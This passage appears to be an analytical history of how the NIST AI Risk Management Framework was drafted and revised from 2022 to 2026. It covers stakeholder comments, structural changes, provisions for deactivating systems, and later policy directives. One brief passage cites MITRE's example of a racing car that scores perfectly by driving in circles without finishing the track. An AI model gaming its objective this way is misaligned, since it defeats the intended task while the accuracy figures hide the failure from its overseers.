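This goes further than the concept paper, which only listed things to consider. But the organisation itself determines which risks are highest, so a developer that does not recognise a catastrophic risk has no reason to stop. NIST stated in the same section that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

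NIST also cut a sentence that both groups had asked it to keep. In March, it had written that for unacceptable risks the question is whether to design, develop or deploy the system "at all". Organisations still had to make a "go/no-go" decision after completing the Map function, but for the gravest risks NIST now described a pause that ends once the risk is under control.

NIST restored the word "catastrophic" after two groups asked for it, and may well have done so because of their letters. The instruction to stop may have come from elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues had also asked NIST to encourage organisations to avoid systems with unacceptable risks, and Color Of Change had demanded in 2021 that firms suspend discriminatory systems.

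NIST did not restore the line about alignment, although MITRE and GovAI each proposed adding alignment to the taxonomy. MITRE gave the example of a racing car whose software learns not to crash. The car could score perfectly by driving in circles without completing the track, so accuracy figures alone would not reveal the failure.

### Other requests on the March draft

NIST took up several of the smaller requests, most readily where it could add an item without changing the framework's structure.

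| Request | Who asked | What NIST did in August |
|---|---|---|
| Consider supply chains in every function | Barrett and colleagues | Added categories on third-party risk to Map and Manage; Govern already had one |
| Make clear where environmental harm belongs | Barrett and colleagues | Added it to the examples of harm |
| List the workers who label data among the people involved | Barrett and colleagues | Did not add them |
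| Make misuse a characteristic of its own | Schuett and Anderljung | Left adversarial use under security and resilience |
| Recommend an internal audit of how well the framework works | Schuett and Anderljung | Did not add it |
| State how often NIST will update the framework, such as every two years | Schuett and Anderljung | Introduced version numbers but set no interval |
| Add traceability as a characteristic | MITRE | Did not add it, but advised keeping records of where training data came from |
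| Add an outcome on redress for people harmed by wrong outputs | MITRE | Did not add one |
| Build on NIST's existing risk framework for information systems | MITRE | Kept a separate framework |

MITRE's last request would have changed the whole project. MITRE argued that AI systems share most of their risks with other digital systems, and that organisations could simply add AI-specific controls to a process they already knew. NIST instead added an appendix on how AI risks differ from those of traditional software. One difference is that developers find it harder to predict how large pre-trained models will fail.

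### The draft Playbook and the autumn comments

In March, NIST planned a Practice Guide as the framework's third part but did not release it before comments were due. GovAI said that its answers to some of NIST's questions depended on the guide, as did Barrett and colleagues. By August the guide had become the Playbook, a separate website with suggested actions and references for each outcome.

The draft Playbook covered only Govern and Map, which together had 33 of the 60 subcategories. Reviewers therefore had no suggested actions for Measure, the function that had grown most. NIST promised material on Measure and Manage later and planned to publish the first full edition in January 2023.

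UC Berkeley found the draft Playbook useful and asked for a version people could download as one document. It also wanted organisations to ask what perverse behaviour a system's objective might reward. This would have brought into the Playbook part of the alignment problem, which NIST had left out of the framework.

The ACLU (2022), a civil liberties group, was more critical of the second draft. NIST had given people affected by AI a "consultative role", but the ACLU wanted them to be key decision-makers. It described hospitals that used an algorithm for predicting patients' costs to decide who needed extra care. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, which made them look healthier than equally sick White patients. The ACLU argued that people involved in designing such a tool could have warned that hospitals would misuse it this way.

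The ACLU also asked for more guidance on when not to build or deploy AI. UC Berkeley urged NIST to keep the passage on stopping development, but the ACLU thought the passage made stopping seem extreme. Organisations often have ordinary reasons to abandon a system. Software for detecting benefit fraud, for example, may cost more to build, audit and correct than it saves. For the same reason, the ACLU disliked the term "pro-innovation", which readers could take as a preference for high-tech solutions even where a simple statistical model works better.

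The ACLU and the industry group ITI raised similar concerns about how NIST treated the end of an AI system's life. ITI repeated its request that NIST illustrate the stages after deployment, including retirement, which it said could bring its own risks. The ACLU found no "off-ramp" in the August diagram of the AI lifecycle. NIST had listed decommissioning in the March diagram, and in August it still mentioned it under Manage. The complaint deserves some weight because two groups with such different interests had little reason to invent the same gap.

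Other industry comments were friendlier. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *CTEC RFI Response RMF 9 29 22* (2022), thanked NIST for creating a voluntary framework. The ACLU thought the voluntary approach was the framework's weakness, because companies that had invested in a profitable tool were unlikely to give it up without a regulator or a binding agreement.

NIST held the third workshop on October 18–19, after the comment deadline and three months before the planned release, to discuss the second draft and the Playbook. The Core's wording on the role of outsiders, at least, barely changed. In both drafts, NIST wanted diverse perspectives, "potentially including" those of stakeholders outside the organisation. MITRE had asked NIST in April to delete "potentially", and the ACLU wanted far more, but NIST kept the word in version 1.0.

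## The January 2023 release and what has happened to the text since

NIST released version 1.0 at a livestreamed event on January 26, 2023, 25 days after the statutory two-year deadline. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, said the agency had carried out Congress's directive. The event page, which NIST created the month before, lists the other speakers (NIST, 2022). Don Graves, the deputy secretary of commerce, came next, followed by Alondra Nelson of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Frank Lucas, by then chairman of the House science committee, sent a recorded message, and Zoe Lofgren spoke as the committee's senior Democrat. Tabassi closed the event after discussions among people from business and civil society.

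NIST said that more than 240 organisations had contributed to the framework, but it described the figure in two ways. Its press release linked the figure to the roughly 400 sets of written comments NIST had received on drafts. In prepared remarks that NIST published, Locascio applied it to everyone the agency had heard from, including people at workshops, public forums and small meetings. The second group should be larger than the first. Either way, the figure measures participation rather than agreement, so it would include any organisation that took part but wanted a very different framework.

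### The documents around the framework

NIST released the Playbook the same day, along with a Roadmap of the research and guidance the framework still needed and a set of statements from organisations that had committed to use or promote the framework. The statements are weak evidence of adoption, because an organisation can promote a voluntary document without changing how it builds AI. NIST describes the Roadmap as a companion to version 1.0, and Locascio said she was counting on the wider community to do much of the "heavy lifting".

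NIST also publishes crosswalks, which match the framework's terms to those in other documents. The August draft included a table of this kind, covering the OECD's AI principles, the EU's proposed AI Act and a 2020 executive order, but NIST left it out of version 1.0. Because the crosswalks are separate, NIST can update them when a foreign law changes without revising the framework. On March 30, 2023, it opened an online Resource Center to hold such material.

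NIST's comment deadline at the end of February 2023 applied only to the Playbook. The agency promised to work comments received by then into a new edition that spring. Locascio expected further editions about every six months.

The framework itself is on a much slower schedule. NIST expects to review it with formal public input no later than 2028. GovAI had asked for a stated interval, such as two years. NIST's deadline allows about five years and is for a review rather than an update.

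### What changed after the August draft

The Core grew from 60 subcategories to 72, while the number of categories stayed at 19.

| Function | Categories in both versions | Subcategories, August 2022 | Subcategories, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 15 | 19 |
| Map | 5 | 18 | 18 |
| Measure | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Manage | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| **Total** | **19** | **60** | **72** |

Under the four additions to Govern, an organisation decides how much risk management it needs given its risk tolerance, keeps an inventory of its AI systems, retires them safely, and defines people's roles in overseeing them. NIST may have added the outcome on retirement partly in response to complaints from the ACLU and ITI that it had neglected the end of a system's life. It also strengthened an existing outcome. In the August draft, executives had to consider decisions about AI risk their responsibility,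 and in version 1.0 they have to take responsibility for them.

NIST adopted one of UC Berkeley's corrections in full and another in part. The framework now calls for a demonstration that the system "to be deployed" is safe, which removes the suggestion that testing could wait until after release. In Measure, NIST restored the reference to risks "enumerated" during Map and told organisations to start with the most significant, which addresses the objection that they might measure only the largest risks. In Manage, however, organisations still have to plan responses only to the risks they consider high priority.

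MITRE had asked for an outcome on redress. Version 1.0 includes something close to this in its Measure function, which says users and affected communities should be able to report problems and appeal a system's outcomes. NIST treats these reports mainly as information for evaluating the system and does not say what an organisation owes someone whose appeal succeeds.

The final text, for which NIST lists Tabassi as the author, keeps the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI but moves fairness from third place to last. NIST gives no reason for the new order, though it does treat validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness and relates accountability and transparency to all the other characteristics. NIST also writes of managing "harmful bias", where in August it had written only "bias". The adjective is consistent with its earlier explanation that bias is not always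 negative.

Between August and January, NIST made several smaller edits that affect how strictly a reader would take the advice. It changed "must" to "should" in the statement that people use judgement in choosing metrics and thresholds, and it changed "always" to "usually" in the statement that trade-offs between characteristics are involved. It also replaced the remark that trustworthiness is more than the sum of its parts with a warning that it is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which implies that a developer cannot offset poor security with high accuracy.

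The definition of safety also changed. In August it explicitly included "physical or psychological harm", but version 1.0 refers only to danger to life, health, property or the environment. Both versions quote the same international standard, so NIST may simply have corrected the quotation. Locascio still followed the August wording at the launch, where she gave the example of AI for medical diagnosis and said it must not cause physical or psychological harm.

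### When development should stop

NIST kept the instruction to stop work on the most dangerous systems, but rewrote the conditions. It changed the wording from a system that "presents the highest risk" in August to one that "presents unacceptable negative risk levels" in version 1.0. The new condition makes more sense, because every organisation has a highest-risk system, even if the risk is small. NIST also put "such as" before its three examples, so an organisation could find a risk unacceptable for some other reason.

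NIST also changed the last word of the passage. In August, work could resume once the organisation had sufficiently "mitigated" the risks, and in January once it had sufficiently "managed" them. Elsewhere in version 1.0, NIST lists transferring or accepting a risk among the possible responses to it. Read literally, the new wording might let a developer resume work after buying insurance, although one could argue that insurance does not "sufficiently" manage a catastrophic risk.

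The organisation still decides what is unacceptable. NIST said that organisations with no existing rules to follow should define their own reasonable risk tolerance.

### The appendices

The August draft had two appendices, one on the tasks of people involved with AI and one on how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. NIST added another on how people and AI systems work together, expanding a short passage from August. In it, NIST warned that in some perceptual judgement tasks an AI system can amplify human bias, so that the two together make worse decisions than either would alone. NIST also called for research on how often, and why, people overrule AI systems.

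The fourth appendix lists the framework's ten attributes, which had been near the front of the August draft. In the appendix, NIST wrote that it described the attributes when work began and that they "have remained intact". The general ideas did remain, but the wording changed. The concept paper had eight attributes, and "pro-innovation" was not among them.

### Turning a system off

The ability to disengage or deactivate an AI system is worth tracking across the versions because organisations rely on it when their other precautions fail. Between March and August 2022, NIST dropped decommissioning, the planned retirement of a system, from its lifecycle diagram but kept a mention under Manage. The August draft's safety section also recommended being able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its expected behaviour.

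In January, NIST added human intervention to that recommendation and gave safe retirement its own outcome in Govern. Manage 2.4 in Tabassi's final text covers deactivation. To achieve that outcome, an organisation needs working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. It must also make specific people responsible for using those mechanisms and ensure they understand their role.

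In the earlier hospital example, software predicts which patients will need intensive care. If staff discover that it keeps missing patients from a group that was rare in the training data, then under Manage 2.4 the hospital should already have a way to stop using the predictions and someone with the authority to do so. To supersede the software rather than just switch it off, the hospital also needs another way to assess patients.

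NIST does not say how many missed patients should trigger the decision or how quickly the hospital must act. It does list response times among the safety measures an organisation should track, so the hospital would at least have a record of how long it took to act.

The trigger is also narrower than it appears. Benefit-fraud detection software could flag exactly the people its designers meant it to flag and still seriously harm claimants who turn out to be innocent. Its results would be consistent with its intended use, so Manage 2.4 would not clearly apply. The agency running it would have to rely on the general instruction to stop when risks are unacceptable, and would have to judge the risks of its own system.

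### The six requirements in the statute

Version 1.0 comfortably meets three of the six requirements. NIST does not prescribe a particular product or name a vendor. It aligned its definition of AI and its diagram of the lifecycle with international work. It incorporated voluntary consensus standards, including ISO's guidance on risk management, though more for vocabulary than for methods.

NIST defined most of the properties on Congress's list. For example, it defined robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances, and validation as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for its intended use. NIST also distinguished transparency, explainability and interpretability, which people often confuse. Transparency can show people what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why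 it did so and what the result means to the user.

The list has gaps, however. NIST used the word "verification" repeatedly without defining it, and it did not define ethics. It described fairness as including concerns for equality and equity, and said that standards of fairness are hard to define because they vary between cultures and applications. It gave three categories of bias (systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive) rather than a definition. The separate glossary of March 2023 was a natural place to define these terms, but it was not part of the framework at release.

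Congress wanted NIST to both identify and provide standards and methods. The framework is a guideline, and the Playbook suggests practices for achieving the framework's outcomes. NIST also pointed readers to its existing frameworks for cybersecurity, privacy and secure software.

It provided much less for assessing whether a particular system is trustworthy. The outcome on fairness, for instance, is that an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, but the text does not specify which test to run or what result would be good enough. NIST attributed this to a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". In *Closing Remarks at the AI RMF Launch*, Tabassi (2023) urged the audience to build the "test beds, benchmarks, and standards that are needed". The requirement is best described as partly met, with the largest part left for later.

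Version 1.0 contains no case studies. In August, NIST had left them for later and for others to provide, writing that outside contributions to the Resource Center could "eventually" include them. The delay was reasonable for a first edition, but the statute requires case studies and makes no exception for first editions. NIST now directs readers to a Resource Center page of use cases, which show how other organisations build on the framework. These partly meet the requirement, though outside the document itself. Locascio's example of medical diagnosis is not a case study, because she was describing what a trustworthy system would be like, not how anyone had used the framework to build one.

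Her statement that NIST had carried out the directive was therefore fair if Congress wanted a framework within about two years, but premature if it wanted the first edition to meet all six requirements.

### Too general and impossible to enforce?

NIST's final edits did not resolve the main objections, which critics had raised before the release. The framework was still voluntary, which the ACLU had considered its weakness. In notes on NIST's August draft, Chris McClean of Avanade called the section on trustworthiness "a very general overview" and could not tell how its headings related to managing risk. He wrote that if the headings were categories of risk, NIST should name what was at risk, such as human safety or an employee's autonomy. Transparency and security would then be ways of controlling those risks. NIST added more definitions to the section but kept its structure.

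McClean also wanted simple guidance on how to set a risk tolerance. Version 1.0 tells organisations to set a reasonable one and document it, but not how to decide what is reasonable.

NIST accepted part of the argument about enforcement. It wrote in version 1.0 that using the framework will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives or culture, which depend on commitment from senior leaders. It also acknowledged that the framework may not yet be easy to apply where people cannot settle how much risk to tolerate. Those cases probably include high-risk and disputed uses of AI.

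At the launch, Locascio and Tabassi both defended the framework as flexible, to allow innovation, and measurable, because people cannot improve what they cannot measure. There was good reason for flexibility, since a small firm and a large bank could not follow the same detailed procedure. The claim that the framework was measurable is harder to reconcile with NIST's admission that reliable measures were lacking.

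Tabassi made a better argument in the same speech. She said that privacy, interpretability, safety and bias involve human judgement and "cannot be reduced to a single threshold or metric". This is a good reason not to impose one number on every industry, but a less persuasive reason to leave out the example thresholds that the Berkeley researchers and GovAI had asked for.

Locascio hoped organisations would incorporate the framework into standards, best practices and guidelines, which a regulator or a large customer could then make compulsory.

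### Generative AI and other profiles

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, gets little attention in version 1.0. NIST listed the "challenging risks" of generative AI among the problems earlier guidance could not handle, and suggested large language models as a subject for a future profile. On July 26, 2024, it published the Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile, numbered NIST AI 600-1. The profile identifies risks specific to generative AI and suggests actions for managing them. It supplements version 1.0 without changing its text.

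The US State Department also adapted the framework, in a profile on AI and human rights for governments, companies and civil society. In January 2025, NIST (2025) directed readers to this profile, and by then it had also added Japanese and Arabic translations of the framework. The framework page no longer mentions the profile.

On April 7, 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to help infrastructure operators choose risk management practices when they use AI.

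### The order to remove diversity language

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. According to a notice on NIST's online edition of the framework, *Executive Summary*, the White House used the plan to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in version 1.0. The closest it comes to climate is its material on the environmental impact of computing, including an outcome in the Measure function on the effects of training and running models. The plan may refer to companion documents, or it may call for NIST to remove related ideas as well as the words themselves.

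The third category in the framework's Govern function gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", and its first outcome is that a diverse team informs decisions about risk. One outcome in Map is that the people who establish a system's context are demographically diverse. NIST also included specialists in diversity and inclusion among those who might help design a system.

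NIST had already asked for a diverse team in its concept paper of December 2021. By August 2022, the category in Govern had its final wording, and NIST was inviting guidance on diversity within the teams that build AI. The August version of the outcome below that category called for people from inside and outside the organisation, so that systems would serve more than "a narrow subset of users". NIST cut both points from the outcome in version 1.0.

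NIST argued for varied teams on practical grounds, saying that people with different backgrounds are more likely to question assumptions about a system's purpose and to notice risks. A revision could keep that argument by referring to disciplines and experience but not demographics. Removing the whole category would be more awkward, because its second outcome covers people's roles and responsibilities in overseeing AI systems, not the make-up of the workforce. NIST would have to move that outcome elsewhere or lose it.

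### Which version is current

Version 1.0 was still the current text in early December 2026. NIST says on its framework page that "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised" and describes a revised version as "in progress" at the Resource Center. Neither notice includes a publication date, an invitation to comment on a draft, or any indication of whether NIST will go beyond the deletions in the Action Plan.

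NIST did hold a comment round in 2026, but on a different document. The NIST programme that covers AI sought comments until October 6 on its TEVV-Athlon Framework, which concerns the evaluation of AI systems. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.)

An executive order of September 29, 2026, directed NIST to use the term "super intelligence" in its communications. NIST updated its main AI topic page the next day. The page is now titled *Super intelligence* and keeps its original 2017 date, but it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

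NIST would number a minor revision 1.1 and a major one 2.0, and record each change in a table. In version 1.0, it also committed to updating the framework through an open process in which all stakeholders can contribute. The statute does not require a public comment period for an update, but it does require NIST to work with other public and private organisations.
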